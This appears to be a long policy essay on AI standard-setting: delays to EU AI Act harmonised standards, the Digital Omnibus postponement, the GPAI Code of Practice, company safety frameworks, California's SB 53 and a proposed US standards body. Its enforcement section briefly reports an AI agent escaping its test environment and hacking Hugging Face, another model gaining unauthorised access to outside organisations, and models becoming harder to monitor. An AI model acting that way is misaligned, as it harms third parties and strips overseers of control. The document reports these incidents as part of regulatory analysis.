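Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires it to look for bias in its data, but doesn't say how to measure bias or how much is too much. A harmonised standard would let the company run the prescribed tests and keep the results. Without one, it has to choose a measure, decide how much bias is acceptable, and write a justification that it may have to defend to a regulator years later.

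This company would assess itself in either case, but some others would lose that option. Makers of certain biometric systems with no harmonised standard to apply must pay a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a government. Makers of some regulated products can skip an outside assessment only if they have standards, or an official substitute, covering all the Act's technical requirements. Similarly, until the EU harmonised a cybersecurity standard for radio equipment in 2025, nearly all manufacturers of that equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments, according to Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards.

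Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies effectively write the standard when no official one exists. If a government agency screens benefit claims with AI, and nobody has set an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier will set one in its internal documents. Courts may later treat those documents as the best evidence of what the law required. The article cites the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. A published limit on errors would have given others a figure to check the system against, though it might not have stopped the officials.

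### From the first request to the October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, only two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025.

The committee could have relied more on international work, but in 2024 it declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC, according to ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two texts define risk differently. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it by the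 probability and severity of harm.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope, and how they fitted together. The committee missed its April deadline. In June the Commission amended its request to match the final Act and set a new deadline of August 2025. This gave the committee about two months to finish work that had already taken two years, and it missed the new deadline too.

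At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft and make final comments before it went out to public consultation (the "enquiry"). If the enquiry vote was positive, the standard could skip the final formal vote. The committee would deal with any remaining comments in the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

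*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The objection has some force because a company may build its product around the first version of a standard, then have to redesign it if a comment that came too late for that version changes the second. But the ordinary procedure had already missed two deadlines, and the public could still comment on every draft.

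### The Digital Omnibus

Official guidance and national preparations for enforcement were also late. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission had told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by missing standards. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, lists the delay of "alternative guidance" among the reasons the postponement was necessary. Gao (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, although the deadline had been August 2025.

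The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. As *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains, the rules would have applied to standalone high-risk systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and to those embedded in products after twelve months. Even if the tools never came, the rules would have applied to standalone systems on 2 December 2027 and to embedded ones on 2 August 2028.

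This proposal would have given companies with experts on the committee a reason to draft slowly, at least until the final dates approached. Telecoms associations wanted to go further and start the rules a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, wanted the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal to be fixed. The consumer organisation BEUC and other campaigners opposed the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical.

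Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 and chose the fixed dates. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) mentions considerable geopolitical pressure on the EU to lighten its rules for technology companies, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay. The final text is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

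| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates give companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but they remove the reward for slow drafting. They only help if people believe the EU will keep them, and companies have now seen it postpone a date at the last moment because the standards weren't ready.

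For some systems, the postponement will last well past the dates in the table. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply unless its maker significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, though one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Where the standards stand

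CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, or how a company organises its design, testing and record-keeping. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, so it now carries a presumption of conformity. The citation came about three years and five months after the original request. Later that month, the Parliament's researchers reported that the other standards were still in development. The most detailed list of these is in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), published on 10 July.

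| Subject | Number | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | Public consultation until 16 July 2026 |
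| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, another vote to come |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July, consultation expected in September |

The late 2026 target therefore looks out of reach for at least the drafts on bias and data. If those consultations started in September and lasted the usual three months or so, they would end in December. The Commission would then still have to assess the final texts and cite them.

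The new dates leave time for this, though perhaps not much for companies to apply the results. The one finished standard also has the same limitation as ISO 14001, since it covers how a company organises its work but not how accurate or unbiased its product must be.

### Why it took so long

The timing of the Commission's request explains part of the delay. The request came while legislators were still negotiating the Act, so experts began writing detailed standards for a law whose wording could change. The request also gave them 23 months. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed considered 18 to 36 months normal for ISO standards, which did not have to satisfy a legislature. But the request's timing can't explain why only one standard was ready more than two years after the Act became final.

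The number of parties also made agreement harder. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In a 2025 document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, officials asked national standards bodies to make sure that their comments were of high quality and reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. The request suggests that this was not happening reliably. Agreement was probably also harder because the text would heavily influence what the law meant in practice, whereas delegates to an ordinary committee can ignore a standard they dislike.

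I think any explanation should include the lack of settled practice, which fits the order in which the standards advanced.

The standard for quality management systems, which firms have run for decades, came first. The standards for bias and data quality, where experts still disagree about what to measure, were furthest behind in July. Smith notes that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art. For example, Just Security points out that the Act requires both effective human oversight and a high level of accuracy, but doesn't specify what to do when humans cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. That choice is partly political, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

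Industry influence is harder to judge. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it said that it held no official figures and did not know whom the experts worked for. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. In November 2026 the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

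Large companies could dominate the committees without having caused the delay. Many businesses wanted the standards, since compliance would be costlier and less certain without them. But Just Security points out that companies on such committees also have an incentive to keep the wording loose. The Commission's complaint about the level of technical detail in the drafts is equally consistent with that incentive and with honest uncertainty about the right tests.

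### The fallback that the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the Act provides a fallback in case the standards do not arrive. It lets the Commission write common specifications, which are its own technical rules and give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission may do so if, among other cases, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no harmonised standard is likely to be cited in the EU's Official Journal within a reasonable period. When a harmonised standard later covers the same requirements, the Commission withdraws its specifications.

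After both deadlines passed, the Commission told the Ombudsman it was not planning to use this power. It said it valued the standards process for reflecting the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

There are decent reasons for that choice. Officials would have faced the same unsettled questions about bias and accuracy, with fewer experts to help them. Volunteers at JTC 21 might have stopped working on drafts that the Commission was about to replace. Companies might have had to adapt twice, first to the specifications and then to the standards.

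But the Commission had already reviewed every draft, and it could have adopted temporary specifications for the less disputed subjects, such as logging. William O. Douglas wanted the SEC to keep its power to intervene as a credible threat, whereas the Commission gave up some bargaining power by saying in advance that it had no plans to act. Article 41 is a weak fallback in any case, because it allows the Commission to act when the standards bodies miss a date but doesn't require it to. The delay would have hurt the companies that had to comply in August 2026, many of which had no seat on the committee.

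### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to a timetable set by the Act.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who began work in the autumn of 2024. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts, but they had no vote, and the chairs decided what to change. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025. The chairs delivered it on 10 July, about ten weeks late but before the obligations began on 2 August.

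The chairs drafting the code had several advantages over JTC 21. They didn't need consensus, they were writing for a small number of developers, and they could draw on safety frameworks that some of those developers had already published. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Commission didn't have to use that power either, but the date was close and nobody had ruled out using it.

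By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must write a safety framework, assess dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, protect the model from theft, and report to the AI Office before release. They must also report serious incidents, and have five days to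 do so for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Much of this is less precise than a standard should be. Developers largely set their own limits on acceptable risk, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. One commitment requires them to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a whole report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist. The Code also gives no presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards and common specifications can provide.

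### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not penalise developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus did not delay these powers.

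The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

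Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer has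 used and what its safety tests found.

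## AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws that rely on them

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The EU's Code of Practice could ask developers for these frameworks because the leading companies had already written some. California and New York have since based laws on them. Policies that companies write for themselves, and can rewrite, therefore now serve many of the purposes of a common standard.

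### How company policy came first

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the models' weights, the learned numbers someone would have to steal to copy a model. The promises didn't say which test results should stop a release. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

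Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would need, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in May 2024. Several companies had volunteered, as often happens in a volunteer's dilemma, and their frameworks differed.

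Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the hoped-for effect a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in this account, but rivals quickly produced their own frameworks, which gives it some support.

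Governments then set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar commitments separately. The governments convened the companies but let each choose its own thresholds, so the deadline could produce many frameworks but not a common one. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and about twelve of them had published a framework by the end of 2025.

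The Frontier Model Forum was the natural place to merge the companies' safety frameworks. In 2025 it published technical reports on risk thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and outside assessment. The reports describe and compare members' practices and give newcomers a vocabulary, but they don't set a minimum standard that members must meet.

### One threshold in three frameworks

Every leading company treats help with biological weapons as a serious danger, so it is a good test of how far the frameworks agree. The comparison below covers the lower threshold, which concerns people without special expertise. It uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI still described as its foundation in May 2026; and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

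| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | People with low to medium resources |
| How much help counts | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it | Meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat | Enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |
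| What the company then does | Keeps up filters, access controls and security for the weights | Puts safeguards in place before release | Makes a case, before release, that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |

All three companies worry about amateurs gaining the abilities of trained people, compare the model's help with what someone could do without it, and require safeguards before the public gets access. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's threshold applies when a team with millions of dollars could use a model, instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need, to develop a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

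The three companies share a list of concerns and a procedure, but not a standard, because their frameworks don't agree on anything that an inspector could measure. Suppose biology graduates in a trial complete a difficult laboratory procedure 40% of the time with a model and 25% of the time with only a search engine. An inspector couldn't tell from any of the frameworks whether that is "significant" or "meaningful" help. Pistillo cites other researchers who made the same complaint about OpenAI's first framework, pointing out that reasonable people could differ about its wording.

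Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It also acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls that each level required, but Anthropic found the lists too rigid, so the current version asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

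Engineers call such an argument a safety case, and British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but not much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and testing confirms this. AI researchers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan don't want regulators to replace safety cases with fixed rules, which they think would go against the purpose of a safety case. But someone has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and at all three companies the people who do this are also responsible for the product.

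Pistillo proposes instead breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller skills that a model must acquire first, and testing for those. The Frontier Model Forum could agree on a preliminary list, and ISO or a national body such as NIST could turn it into a formal standard that every framework cites. These skills would be easier to test for than "significant help", and the tests would give earlier warning, but someone would still have to set the number of skills at which a model has too many.

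### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave competition as the reason. In the old policy, the company promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

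Some promises remain unconditional, such as Anthropic's promise to maintain at least its present protections against misuse for biological weapons. Its promises to delay a model are conditional and apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
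| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

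The last row, which is not in Anthropic's table, describes the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

The clauses came close to being tested on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automating AI research, based on what it expected from future models. The filing doesn't identify the models or give dates for them, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Anthropic had just stated that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Even if a highly capable model is imminent, neither promise to delay is likely to apply. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead is hard to get. Strong evidence that every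 competitor is safe would be even harder to get, since nobody has the right to inspect them all.

OpenAI may lower its safety framework's requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

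There is a reasonable argument for these clauses, but it covers only dangers that a rival's product can supply just as well. If an equally capable model without filters is freely available, someone whom Anthropic's filters turn away can use that model instead, so Anthropic loses customers and the filters protect almost nobody. The argument does little to excuse weak controls on an AI system that might sabotage its own developer's research, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that system any safer. It also doesn't apply before the rival has released anything, and on this point OpenAI's clause is stricter than the general complaint about racing.

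Anthropic's second clause is almost a textbook statement of an assurance problem, since the company promises to match competitors who are careful. In the first, Anthropic goes further and promises restraint when it is alone in the lead, although that is also when it has the least to lose from restraint. OpenAI's clause fits the pattern less well, because it allows the company to lower its standards when a rival is careless but doesn't commit it to raising them when a rival is careful. However, OpenAI must announce any such change, which makes the clause awkward to use as an excuse.

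A company's conduct is better evidence of its intentions than its wording. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models. It had already let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which the White House accord of September 2026 recommended for the whole industry. A company that wanted only an excuse would be unlikely to have taken these steps alone. Amodei also wants a law that would require every company to accept such evaluators, which free riders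 would usually oppose.

This evidence is limited, because outsiders can't compare the six weeks with a schedule they have never seen, and the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus by a frequent critic of AI developers, concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators but won't slow frontier AI development on its own. So Anthropic seems willing to accept moderate disadvantages without assurance from its rivals, but not the largest ones. This looks like an assurance problem in which the company alone decides when it has been assured.

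### How well companies have kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of compliance, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score may mean only that a company said nothing, which is more understandable for security measures than for testing. But if outsiders cannot see whether a company has kept a promise, the promise gives its rivals no assurance.

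Evidence on the frameworks comes largely from the companies. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that, after the policy's first year, it found several places where it had fallen short. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin. These lapses are minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, saying that the three-month interval had led to rushed tests.

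Changes to the rules matter more than lapses like these. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to the policy's changelog, in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for the third level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from many users getting round the filters, not from stolen model weights. That may well be right, but a requirement does little to constrain a company that can amend it a week before it applies.

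ISO would need years to make as many revisions, and some of Anthropic's changes clearly improved the text. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic decided that AI progress at a steady rate would not count as "dramatic acceleration", even if it would have slowed without AI tools. After the February rewrite, the policy still obliges Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, Anthropic must also get the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Mowshowitz's claim in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite left "no commitments, only statements of intent" is therefore too strong, though it is closer to the truth on the question of when to stop.

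The newer parts of the policy have begun to produce evidence that outsiders can use. Anthropic now sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds such workarounds.

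METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with access to an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automating research. That threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought that the public version understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

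METR's review is a far better check than the pollution auditors in Gujarat provided under the old system, because Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and METR published its disagreement. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review, although METR was free to say when redactions affected its findings. The episode also shows that a threshold containing a number can still leave much room for judgement.

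### A circle of references

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's.

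This was a sensible way to start, because legislators could require practices that several companies had already shown to be workable. The difficulty appears when someone tries to find out how much help with a biological weapon is too much:

1. SB 53 tells the developer to explain what thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it takes account of national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.
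2. The developer's framework describes a threshold in general terms. Anthropic's adds that standards bodies and auditors might one day review developers' arguments and enforce high quality.
3. The standards bodies have no agreed test to adopt. Pistillo's plan, like much of the thinking in this field, is for them to build on a consensus among the companies.
4. The companies' consensus, so far as the Frontier Model Forum has recorded it, consists largely of what their frameworks have in common.

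Each step is reasonable and nobody has refused to act, but each document relies on another for the answer, much as the New York Fed, the Bank of England and the bankers' association passed the LIBOR proposals along. The resulting standards deadlock is hard to notice because everyone involved keeps publishing new documents.

The laws have also encouraged companies to keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Similarly, according to its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such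 as SB 53's, in separate compliance documents.

California's SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the safety framework it publishes under the law, so each ambitious promise in the framework increases the company's legal risk. Companies therefore have a reason to put modest promises in the framework and more ambitious ones elsewhere. They also have an honest reason to keep a separate safety policy, since one written by lawyers would probably be worse. Canadian chemical firms had the same worry about legal risk when their lawyers told them not to sign a statement of good intentions.

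### What the laws settle for themselves

Some parts of SB 53 don't depend on what any company writes.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Which developers must publish a framework? | The law: those that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| What is a catastrophe? | The law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
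| Which capabilities are too dangerous? | The developer |
| Which tests show this, and what is a pass? | The developer |
| Which safeguards are strong enough? | The developer |
| How soon must a developer report a critical incident? | The law: within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| What is the penalty? | The law: up to $1 million for each violation |

The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, set up an oversight office within its financial regulator, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

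These fixed rules are worth having because incident reports could let outsiders check AI developers' claims, as the toxic emissions register let them check the chemical industry's. But a developer must first recognise that an incident has happened, and the reports record only failures, whereas the register covers ordinary operation too. The frameworks can also lead to prompt disclosure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a forthcoming model having "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework.

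Enforcement will be easiest where the law sets a number, such as a reporting deadline. California's attorney general can establish that a report arrived on day 20, or that a company never did an assessment its framework promised. But if the company did the assessment and concluded that the help its model gives an amateur was not "significant", the attorney general has no outside measure to prove it wrong, and would have to show that the company misled the public or ignored its own procedure.

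The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could have judged whether a model created such a risk independently of any company's framework. The version that Governor Hochul agreed to sign instead relies mainly on disclosure, as California's law does.

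## The 2026 attempt to create a US standards body for frontier AI

California can fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, but developers still decide which tests show danger and what counts as a pass. In 2026, some leading developers and the White House tried to create a national body that could settle such questions for the whole industry. Most published reporting on that body relies on unnamed sources. The year's talks also produced a short voluntary accord between President Trump and six companies, which is public.

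### How the plan passed from the White House to the companies

OpenAI first asked for federal rules in early June, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each provision of the blueprint to identify what Congress would have to decide. The same week, Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models to call "covered frontier models".

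Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, instead of a new federal agency. It would test the most powerful systems before release. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界 (JRJ), dates the proposal to 14 July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to attract top engineers and pay for large amounts of computing power.

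Meanwhile, officials were finishing the voluntary framework for vetting models that the June order required. They went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller labs objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). The government may have good reasons to hide test questions that would help an attacker, but if only selected companies can read the framework, nobody else can check a model against it, so it can't serve as a common standard.

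The White House also considered a body run jointly by government and industry, and drafted an executive order. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. The fullest summary of its report is in Chinese, in Li's (李) *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which says the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it stalled because it had too little support inside the administration. Both could be true, since officials who already disliked the idea would have found the executives' objections useful.

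The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that the industry should agree on standards before the government went any further. The three companies were already discussing a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their discussions began before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

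| When | What happened | Who was to act next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules | Congress and the administration | Public document |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposed a US-led body on FINRA's model | The US government, with industry money | Public proposal |
| Summer | The White House drafted an order for a joint body, and the draft stalled | The companies, which the White House told to agree first | Anonymous sources |
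| September | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned SAFA | The three companies themselves | OpenAI confirmed the talks; the details are anonymous |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies signed an accord | The companies, and perhaps Congress later | Public text |

If these reports are right, the companies asked the government to act, and the government told them to agree first. Unlike the students in the seizure experiment, they weren't confused about who was handling the matter. The White House had a reasonable motive for this, because an order creating a body that big developers refused to join might have achieved little. In 1935 the SEC also preferred that stockbrokers organise themselves.

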